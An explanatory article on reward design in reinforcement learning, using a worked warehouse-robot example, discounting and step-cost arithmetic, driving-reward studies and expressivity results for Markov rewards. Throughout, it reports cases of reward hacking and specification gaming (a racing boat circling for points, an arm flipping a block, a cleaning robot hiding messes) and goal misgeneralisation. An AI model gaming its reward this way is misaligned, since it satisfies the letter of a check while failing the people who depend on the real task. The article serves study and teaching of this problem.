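# Simple reward functions and the gap between the intended task and what an agent optimises

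## Background: an agent, a reward function and an intended task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent's actions numerical scores, and the agent gradually shifts towards behaviour that has earned higher scores. Researchers have used the method to train walking robots, game players and advertising systems, and AI companies now use it to train large language models.

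The reward function is often a short rule, such as a point for a win, for each can collected, or for code that passes its tests. A short rule is easy to write and check, but its author almost always cares about more than it covers. Agents trained on such rules sometimes find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

### States, actions and returns

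The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as where a robot is and what it is carrying, and picks one of the actions available in that state. The environment then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a single number as its reward. The state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

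A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be random, in which case it gives each action a probability. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and the return is their sum. Many systems count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about a third as much (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, which works if the run ends at some point. If the run never ends, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity with γ = 1, but to 100 with γ = 0.99.

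Training searches for policies with a higher expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness involved. Some methods estimate the expected return of each action in each state and favour the actions with higher estimates. Others adjust the policy directly, making actions that were followed by high returns more likely. In both cases, the reward is the only measure of success the learning algorithm receives.

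Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for getting out and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. Any policy that eventually gets out has a return of 1, whether it takes 20 steps or 20,000, so training doesn't favour the quicker one. A designer who wants speed could instead give a reward of −1 at every step, and the two policies would then have returns of −20 and −20,000.

### A warehouse robot

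A slightly larger example, with invented numbers, can illustrate most of the problems that simple rewards cause. A robot moves parcels from a loading dock into two storage bays. The near bay is one step from the dock and the far bay is five. Lifting a parcel and setting one down take one step each. A round trip therefore takes 4 steps to the near bay (lift, move, set down, return) and 12 to the far bay. The robot can lift a parcel anywhere, including in a bay.

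A shift lasts 840 steps, and there are always more parcels on the dock than the robot can move in that time. One parcel in five is perishable. The robot's scanner reads this from the parcel's label, so the information is part of the state.

The designer's reward function gives the agent 1 for each parcel it sets down in any bay, plus a bonus b if that bay is the far one.

| What the robot does in a step | Reward |
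|---|---|
| Sets a parcel down in the near bay | 1 |
| Sets a parcel down in the far bay | 1 + b |
| Anything else | 0 |

Rewards count equally throughout the shift unless a discount factor is given, and the size of b is still open.

The designer added the bonus because the far bay is cold. The designer wants every parcel that leaves the dock to go into storage once and stay there, with the perishable ones in the far bay. Ordinary parcels can go in either bay, and storing more of them in a shift is better.

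### Sparse rewards and coarse rewards

Simple rewards have two common shortcomings, one of which is that they are often sparse. A reward is sparse if it is zero except at rare events, such as winning a game. Sparse rewards slow learning because an agent that starts with random moves may go a very long time without reaching such an event, and until it does, every policy it tries earns the same reward of zero.

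A reward function is coarse if it gives the same reward to outcomes that the designer would tell apart. Coarseness need not slow learning, but the reward does not steer training towards any one of these outcomes, so the agent may learn to produce the one the designer likes least.

Language models now train on many pass/fail rewards. A verifier, which is a program such as a set of tests or a checker for mathematical answers, decides whether the model's answer earns the reward. The model may write thousands of words before it receives this single reward, and a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, because the evaluator maps many different behaviours to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same.

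The warehouse reward, by contrast, is hardly sparse, since a robot shuttling to the near bay earns a point every fourth step. But it is coarse, because a crate of fish set down in the warm near bay earns as much as a box of screws.

A reward can be infrequent and still capture the whole intended task. A chess program that receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss is rewarded only at the end of the game, but that is enough if its designer cares only about the result. More frequent rewards can therefore speed up learning without capturing any more of the task.

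### The task, the reward and what the agent pursues

The intended task is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the warehouse, this includes keeping perishables in cold storage, as well as many things the designer never thought to mention, such as not crushing the parcels. The reward function is the rule in the code. Theorists often imagine a second rule, the true reward, which would score behaviour exactly as the designer does. The rule the agent trains on is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward.

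The goal a trained agent pursues is roughly the one that best explains its behaviour, including in situations that training did not cover. This goal may not match the reward function or the intended task.

The gap between the task and the reward exists before training starts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) puts errors of this sort in a separate category and gives a useful test for them. If the formal objective is wrong, maximising it leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More training cannot help, because the agent is already learning to maximise the wrong objective.

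The gap between the reward and the agent's goal arises during training, and it can arise even when the reward matches the intended task. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that earns 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. In those mazes, going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects, and its training rewards do not determine which.

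Hubinger and colleagues also defined the usual names for the two gaps. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and the objective of the trained system itself. (AI researchers use "alignment" for the general problem of getting a system to do what people intend.)

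The second definition applies only to a trained network that itself searches over possible actions or plans and ranks them by some internal objective. Whether a network does this is a fact about its internals. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which people have optimised to keep water in a bottle but which doesn't optimise anything itself. For systems in general they use a weaker notion, the behavioural objective, which is whatever the system's behaviour appears to optimise. This is closer to the loose sense of "pursues" above. They concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

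In practice, you can often tell from the score which gap caused unwanted behaviour. If an agent does something unwanted and its proxy return is high, the fault lies in the reward function. If the proxy return is also low, the agent may not have learned the task yet, or it may have learned to pursue something that coincided with the reward only during training. Competent behaviour suggests the second explanation, as when a maze agent walks straight to a red vase every time.

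### A short history of the idea

The worry that a machine will pursue its stated goal at the expense of the intended one predates modern reinforcement learning by decades. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a December 1959 lecture. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener noted that checkers programs could already learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he imagined a similar machine learning to wage nuclear war from war games. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine could win on points at the cost of national survival. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before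 learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast or too irrevocably for people to step in before the action is complete, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not just something that resembles it. A badly chosen purpose matters less if someone can notice the result and switch the machine off.

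Management researchers have studied a similar problem in people. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of a 1975 paper, describes the claims division of an insurance company. The best workers got a 5 percent annual raise, nearly everyone else got 4 percent, and even grossly negligent workers got 3 percent. However, workers who were absent or late three times within six months lost the entire raise. As a result, the company got good attendance rather than the good performance it hoped for.

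The 1995 version adds a case from Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for judging a person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. Of 598 such proceedings in 1993, 570 ended with a finding of incapacity. This suggests that the fees influenced the findings, but Kerr does not say how many of the people really were incapacitated, so the figure cannot show how much the fees mattered. He lists a fascination with "objective" criteria among the causes of such schemes. Managers look for simple, countable standards, which may work where the job is highly predictable but tend to go wrong elsewhere. A designer who rewards a robot for each parcel is in much the same position as these managers.

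Goodhart's law comes from economics and is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. Most people know it as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The original, as reported in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is more specific and says that a statistical pattern is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Amodei and colleagues apply the law to an office-cleaning robot whose success is ordinarily proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

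Reinforcement learning grew up around an optimistic idea, the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) works out the conditions that goals have to meet for this to be true. Meeting them ensures only that a suitable reward function exists, and the designer still has to find it.

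The two current names came later. Amodei and colleagues listed "reward hacking" among five practical research problems in AI safety. They described it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the designer's objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes might close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up might make new ones. Their main argument was that such cases are a proper subject for research because they have general causes, such as goals that the agent can only partly observe, and are not just individual designers' mistakes. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, has since given a similar example of a delivery robot that puts all the mail in the garbage so that none is left undelivered.

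In *Specification gaming*, written for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The term is not limited to the reward, because they counted the training environment as part of the specification too. By then they had collected about 60 examples, including a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing. In another, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down and collected the reward without stacking anything.

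Krakovna and colleagues add that this behaviour is a good sign if the aim is only to test a learning algorithm, since the agent has found a new way to get the reward. It becomes a problem when someone wants the blocks stacked. Whether behaviour counts as gaming therefore depends on the intended task as well as on the agent and its reward.

The term "reward hacking" is still used loosely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gave it a formal definition, but Wang and colleagues list specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation as synonyms or close relatives. Goal misgeneralisation is the red-door case, in which the reward may be correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Grouping it with the others hides the difference between this problem and a faulty reward. In the narrower sense, reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour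 that does badly at the intended task.

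## How a few payments determine what the agent does

The designer of the warehouse robot still has to choose b, the bonus for the far bay. A reward function and a discount factor give every policy an expected return and so rank the policies, and training pushes the agent towards the top of that ranking. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) judge a reward function by how closely this ranking matches the one that a person with a stake in the task would give. The warehouse is simple enough that you can work out the ranking by hand for any value of b.

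### Choosing the bonus

Two assumptions keep the sums short. The robot has to be back at the dock when the shift ends, and each parcel earns its payment only once. (Without the second rule, the robot could earn more by lifting and setting down the same parcel over and over.)

A trip to the near bay takes 4 steps and earns 1, which is 1/4 per step. A trip to the far bay takes 12 steps and earns 1 + b, which is (1 + b)/12 per step. The far bay therefore earns more per step when the bonus b is more than 2. In an 840-step shift, the robot earns the most by making 210 trips to the near bay if b is less than 2, or 70 trips to the far bay if b is more than 2.

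The threshold depends on the floor plan as well as the payments. If the far bay were one step closer to the dock, a round trip would take 10 steps. The reward per step would be (1 + b)/10 for the far bay and 1/4 for the near bay, so the threshold would drop to 1.5. With a bonus of 1.75, the agent would then fill the far bay in this building but the near bay in the original one, even though the reward function is the same.

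The designer instead wants the agent to take the short trip for four of every five parcels and the long trip for the perishable one. These five trips take 28 steps in total, so a shift has time for 30 such rounds, enough to put 150 parcels in suitable places. The table compares this plan's return with those of the two extremes.

| Bonus b | 210 near trips | Designer's plan (120 near, 30 far) | 70 far trips |
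|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 150 | 70 |
| 1 | 210 | 180 | 140 |
| 1.9 | 210 | 207 | 203 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 2.1 | 210 | 213 | 217 |
| 3 | 210 | 240 | 280 |

The designer's plan is never the single best policy. At b = 2 it ties with every other policy that keeps the robot busy, including one that puts screws in the cold bay and fish in the warm one. If the designer raised the bonus gradually, the best policy would stay the same until b passed 2, then switch to sending everything to the other bay.

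### Why the behaviour jumps

The return depends only on how often the agent does each thing that earns a reward. Theorists use visit counts, which record how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state. The return is a weighted sum of the visit counts, with the rewards as the weights. If N is the number of parcels set down in the near bay and F the number set down in the far bay, the return is

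N + (1 + b)F

and the length of the shift imposes the limit 4N + 12F ≤ 840.

On a graph with N along one axis and F along the other, the possible shifts fill a triangle whose corners are an idle shift, 210 near trips and 70 far trips. Shifts with equal returns lie on a straight line, and changing b tilts that line. The best shift is the last point of the triangle that the line touches as it slides outwards. This point is a corner unless the line is parallel to the triangle's long edge, which happens at b = 2. A small change in the tilt either leaves the best shift at the same corner or moves it all the way to the next one.

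The same thing happens in any problem with a finite number of states and actions. The possible visit counts form a shape with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. Because the return is linear in the visit counts, at least one corner always gives the highest return. As a payment gradually changes, the best behaviour therefore stays the same until the payment crosses a threshold, then switches abruptly.

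A mixture can still be best if a second limit applies. Suppose there are only ten parcels on a quiet day, and the robot has a fixed number of steps to deal with them.

| Steps available | Best policy if b is between 0 and 2 | Best policy if b is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 far | 10 far |
| 80 | 5 near, 5 far | 2 near, 6 far, 2 left on the dock |
| 36 | 9 near, 1 left on the dock | 3 far, 7 left on the dock |

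With 120 steps, the robot has time to take all ten parcels to the far bay, and it does so for any bonus above zero, whether or not they are perishable. With 80 steps, ten near trips would leave 40 steps spare. Each far trip takes 8 more steps than a near one, so the robot can take five of the ten parcels to the far bay instead. When the bonus is above the threshold, the robot earns more reward by giving up three near trips to make a sixth far one, which leaves two parcels on the dock.

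A designer who tried b = 0.1 on days with plenty of time would see every perishable parcel go into cold storage and might conclude that the bonus worked. On a normal shift with the same bonus, the robot would take all of them to the warm bay. On an 80-step day with a small bonus, five parcels go to the far bay, but the reward doesn't determine which five. If two of the ten are perishable and the robot picks five at random, the chance that both end up in cold storage is only 2 in 9.

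*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives a standard textbook example in which a robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns with a wall in the middle. One exit gives a reward of +1 and the one beside it gives −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Entering any other square gives a fixed reward r, and the best policy depends on r.

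| Reward r for each ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it pays −1 |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Prefer a longer and safer route to +1 |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Take no risk of slipping into −1, even if that means pushing against a wall many times |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

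The rewards at the two exits don't change from row to row. Gao introduces r as a penalty for the time and energy each move takes, but r also determines how much risk the robot accepts. If a designer changed r from −0.04 to −0.01 to make the robot a bit less hurried, the robot would also walk into walls on purpose.

### Discounting

The discount factor can change the best policy as well, even if the designer thinks of it as a technical setting. Suppose the robot has a single parcel to deliver. It sets the parcel down on step 3 if it chooses the near bay and on step 7 if it chooses the far bay, so the far payment arrives four steps later and counts for γ⁴ as much. The far bay is better when

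(1 + b)γ⁴ > 1

With no discounting, any bonus above zero is enough. With γ = 0.99 the bonus has to be more than about 0.04, and with γ = 0.9 more than about 0.52.

Over a long shift, discounting makes much less difference. If the robot goes on making the same trip indefinitely, its payments form a geometric series, and the far bay is better when

1 + b > γ⁻⁴ + 1 + γ⁴

With γ = 1 the right-hand side is 3, which gives the earlier threshold of b = 2. With γ = 0.9 the threshold rises only to about 2.18, because losing two deliveries to the long trip matters far more than waiting four steps for a payment. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot therefore takes a lone parcel to the far bay but takes a steady stream of parcels to the near one.

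In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on reward design, Knox uses a smaller example. An agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each. The first loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. The first is better if the discount factor γ is below 0.5, and the second is better if γ is above 0.5.

He also suggests working out how long it takes for a reward to shrink to a tenth of its value. Self-driving software often takes ten steps per second. At that rate, a reward falls to 10% after about 2 seconds with γ = 0.9, 23 seconds with γ = 0.99 and 4 minutes with γ = 0.999. So with γ = 0.99, an event a minute away has almost no influence on what the car does, even though that value sounds close to no discounting.

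The warehouse designer could run into the same problem with a penalty for spoiled food. If the fish spoils 100 steps after the robot leaves it in the warm bay, a penalty of 1,000 at that moment, discounted at 0.9 per step, counts for less than 0.03 when the robot chooses the bay. The robot loses more than that by receiving a payment of 1 one step late.

Discounting is useful because it keeps the return finite in a run that never ends. Gao points out that a factor of 0.9 can also represent a 10% chance that the run ends at each step. Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor, which helps define the best policy, from the one the learning algorithm uses to keep training stable. In the papers he has seen on deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks), the second is usually 0.99 or lower. For tasks that end, he recommends no discounting in the task definition, partly because people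 don't judge outcomes that way and partly because it makes the return harder to interpret.

### Step costs, scale and constants

Designers often subtract a small penalty at every step to encourage speed. In a shift fixed at 840 steps, a penalty of 0.3 per step lowers every policy's return by 252, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

The result changes if the robot can end its shift early by switching itself off. Suppose b = 1 and the cost is still 0.3. A near trip now earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and a far trip earns 2 − 3.6 = −1.6. Every delivery has a negative return, so the best policy is to switch off at once for a return of zero.

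Smaller penalties have less obvious effects. On a quiet day with ten parcels, 120 steps and a bonus of 1, the best policy takes every parcel to the far bay if the penalty is below 0.125 per step, takes every parcel to the near bay if it is between 0.125 and 0.25, and does nothing if it is higher. The designer may have wanted to discourage dawdling, but the penalty also makes the far bay less rewarding because trips there take longer.

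Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are best. Payments of 10 and 30 lead to the same best policy as payments of 1 and 3, although the size of the numbers can affect how smoothly a learning algorithm runs. Adding the same constant to every reward can change which policies are best, depending on the task. Knox's condition for avoiding this is that all possible runs from each state have the same length, so that every policy gains the same amount. Every policy also gains the same amount in a discounted task that never ends, because adding a constant k at each step adds k/(1 − γ) to every return. Muslimani and colleagues include this case in a proof that such changes preserve the whole ranking of policies.

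Tasks that end on success or failure don't meet the condition. The maze robot that receives −1 at each step has a reason to get out quickly. If a programmer adds 2 to every reward to avoid negative numbers, the robot receives +1 at each step and its best policy is to stay in the maze forever. This is the bottom row of Gao's table.

Some training code also changes the rewards before the agent learns from them, commonly by clipping, which replaces any reward outside a range such as −1 to 1 with the nearest end of the range. Knox's example is a reward function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. After clipping to that range, the two rewards are equal in size. In the warehouse, clipping at 1 would remove the bonus, so no value of b would send a parcel to the far bay.

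### Rewards that make risks acceptable

The expected return is an average, so a reward function also determines which gambles are worth taking. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with three possible outcomes for a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of −50. These numbers rank the outcomes sensibly, but a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. To match that preference, the designer would have to set the return of a crash below −90.

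Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, looked for this kind of error in published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, nearly all in simulation, and studied 10 of them in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. They also drew up eight checks that a designer can make on a reward function with little or no training of an agent. A reward function that fails any of the first five has something wrong with it, while failing one of the last three is a warning sign.

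| Check | What counts as a failure | What they found in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payments for how to behave, added to help learning, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 clearly had such payments, and none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preferences | A higher return for a run that people agree is worse | 7 of the 9 they could test |
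| Risk tolerance | Gambles come out ahead that people would refuse | The other 2 of the 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained agents show unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | No disasters, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track when a better line was available |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | All 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two payments measure the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | No count |
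| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until one particular agent behaves well | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out details such as the discount factor or what ends a run | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, they compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Without discounting, the run that crashed had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions.

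One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave a reward of 1 for each metre of progress, while the penalty for total collision damage was 0.00002. Over a drive of one kilometre, the car that crashed halfway had a return of 501 and the parked car had a return of 0. Apart from the reward it missed on the second half of the drive, the car lost almost nothing by crashing. Even with a penalty of 100 for the crash, its return would have been much higher than the parked car's, because it receives the progress reward 500 times and the crash penalty only once.

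The other two reward functions did rank the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each would tolerate. They looked for the probability of success p at which a risky drive and a parked car have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which attempting a task and waiting have the same expected return. One reward function, by Isele and colleagues, was for a car crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and has a return of 0.8. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit has a return of −1, and one that crashes halfway across has a return of −10.1. Solving 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1 gives p = 0.835, so setting off has a higher expected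 return than waiting if fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash.

To compare the indifference point with real drivers, they converted it into distance. At that point, the car completes about five crossings for every crash, plus half a crossing on the attempt that fails. Each crossing is about 0.02 km long, so the car travels about 0.11 km per collision. The other reward function's indifference point was safer, at about 1 km per collision. Even under that function, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

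These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven reward functions was for a racing game, where crashing matters less. The calculation shows that a car that can't yet drive safely would earn no more reward by staying parked. It doesn't show that the trained cars drove that badly, because a car that learns to drive well collects more reward than one that crashes, even when the penalty for crashing is tiny.

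Some researchers may have kept the crash penalty low on purpose. If the penalty is too high, an inexperienced agent may correctly learn that it does better by not moving, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that the task shouldn't change to suit the agent's current skill. They suggest starting with a better policy, or using a low penalty early in training and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves.

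The warehouse designer could apply the second check in a minute. With b = 1, keeping all the fish cold has a return of 180, while sending everything to the near bay has a return of 210 but leaves 42 perishable parcels in the warm.

### How well people predict what a reward will do

Specialists made the errors in the driving papers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested people who were mostly new to the subject. The study compared reward functions with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end of a task, such as "the suitcase is in the office". The researchers expected goals to be easier.

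The 30 participants were recruited online, and 21 of them had never taken a course in AI. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car that had to pick up a passenger and charge its battery. Each task had six or seven possible facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance.

Half of the participants watched a video of the desired behaviour and then specified it, once by choosing the facts to achieve and once by filling in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was true. The researchers computed the best policy for each table and checked whether it matched the video. The other half saw a correct goal or reward function and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would lead to. Everyone completed all three tasks, which gave 45 answers for each method in each half.

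| Test | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying behaviour, main study | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Specifying, with videos that showed facts becoming false (5 people) | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Specifying, with scores for facts only and not for actions (15 people, one task) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 93.3% | 91.1% |

Goals seem to have done poorly in the main study mostly because of one misunderstanding. People listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, so the goal was impossible to achieve by the end. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to make this clearer, the difference almost disappeared. They concluded that non-experts can specify and interpret rewards about as well as goals. Participants still preferred goals by a wide margin, and in the main study they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward function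 and 82 to write a goal.

The samples were small, and the tasks left out most of what causes trouble in the warehouse and on the road. Rani and colleagues note that their agents couldn't get stuck in loops and that no outcome was uncertain. Even in these simpler tasks, more than half of the reward functions in the main study produced the wrong behaviour. The high prediction scores are also less impressive than they look, because picking the right video from three is easier than foreseeing a behaviour that nobody has suggested.

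Even people trained in reinforcement learning often choose the wrong reward function. Researchers often use a small game called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as much time as possible not hungry. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for this game. The correct choice was the one that trained better agents. Given only the reward functions and a ranking of 12 example runs from best to worst, the participants chose correctly 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance.

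The success rate rose to 93% when participants also saw a score that measured how well each reward function agreed with the ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the self-driving example above, the reward function and a cautious person agree on five of the six pairs of outcomes, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The ranking in the study came from the game's own measure of success, so it was more reliable than an expert's opinion might be. The researchers also didn't count the time it would take to produce a ranking.

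Knox's lecture describes an earlier experiment in which experts wrote their own reward functions for the same game. For a version with the food and water 15 steps apart, 53% of them submitted a reward function whose best policy did poorly. Most of the experts (83%) had ranked the situations from best to worst and scored them to match, without working out how the scores would add up over time. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each score seems reasonable for a single step, but at that distance the agent does better to stay beside the water and remain hungry for the whole game, drinking and collecting 0.3 at most steps. If it went to the food, it would probably become thirsty on the way and be unable to eat when it arrived.

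## What a short reward function leaves out

Changing the numbers would have fixed many of the reward functions in the driving papers. The warehouse needs a slightly longer rule, because no value of b makes the designer's plan the single best policy. The plan is the best policy if the designer gives the far-bay bonus only for perishable parcels, sets it above 2 and makes the robot take parcels in the order they arrive. A robot that could choose its parcels would get more reward by moving only the perishable ones. Some other tasks are harder, because no reward that scores one step at a time can express them.

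### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole runs. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

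Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. The same structure arises in the warehouse if a customer wants perishable and ordinary parcels in separate bays but doesn't mind which kind goes where.

| Perishable parcels | Ordinary parcels | Acceptable to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Near bay | Far bay | Yes |
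| Far bay | Near bay | Yes |
| Near bay | Near bay | No |
| Far bay | Far bay | No |

A reward function that expressed this task would make both acceptable policies optimal. One of these policies sends perishable parcels to the near bay and the other sends them to the far bay, so both bays would be optimal choices for perishable parcels. The same is true for ordinary parcels. The robot could then put everything in one bay without losing any reward, so the two unacceptable policies would be optimal as well.

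The customer cares about how two decisions fit together, but the reward scores each decision separately. The designer can get around this by recording in the state which kind of parcel is in which bay and penalising any parcel that breaks the pattern. Bowling and three colleagues note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that later work by Abel's group resolved the two-state example with a simple procedure for building a richer state.

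Another example is a robot on a grid that should pick any one of the four directions and always move that way. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others. To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another, although they warn that such trends may not hold in other environments.

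The designer has more options if the acceptable policies don't need equal returns. Suppose the customer only objects to having both kinds of parcel in the far bay. No reward function gives the other three policies equal returns and this one a lower return. But a lower reward for the far bay gives all three a higher return than the policy the customer objects to, which may be good enough.

Given a full description of a small environment, an algorithm can find a suitable reward function or show that there isn't one. It writes each requirement as an inequality between returns and solves the inequalities together, which takes a reasonable amount of time as long as the rewards can be any numbers. In the *Appendix* to the full paper, Abel and colleagues show that if every reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward function can produce a given list of rankings is NP-hard, which means that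 no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Limiting rewards to a few values can therefore make a reward function harder to find, even though it is simpler to state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that a reward function can express a task in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both. The paper leaves open what happens when the designer doesn't know the environment exactly, which is usually the case outside a simulator.

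For any policy that picks a definite action in each state, there is a reward function that makes it optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives one that is +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy would take and −1 otherwise. However, the designer has to know the right action in every state already, and most people use reinforcement learning because they don't.

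### Conditions on the goal

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express if the discount factor may vary from step to step. They describe a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk, and the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is new.

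| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | A preference for A over B survives when the designer mixes each with the same chance of C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
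| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step |

If the preferences meet all five, the value u of a history can be built up one step at a time:

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history)

Here r is the reward and γ the discount factor for that step. The last condition rules out the separate-bays task. An ordinary parcel belongs in the near bay if the perishable ones are in the far bay, and in the far bay if they are in the near one. But an earlier step can only shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, not reverse it.

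Completeness rules out values that people can't compare, and some philosophers think justice and mercy are such values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that relying on a reward function excludes goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. For example, no single reward can match the preference of a designer who would not accept any risk of injury, however small, for any number of extra parcels.

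Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose the designer wants to store as many parcels as possible while damaging no more than one per shift on average. A careful shift stores 150 parcels and damages none, and a fast shift stores 200 and damages two. The designer prefers the careful shift, because the fast one breaks the limit. This preference reverses when each option is mixed equally with careful shifts. Careful shifts alone still store 150 parcels, while alternating fast and careful shifts stores 175 on average and damages one, which is within the limit.

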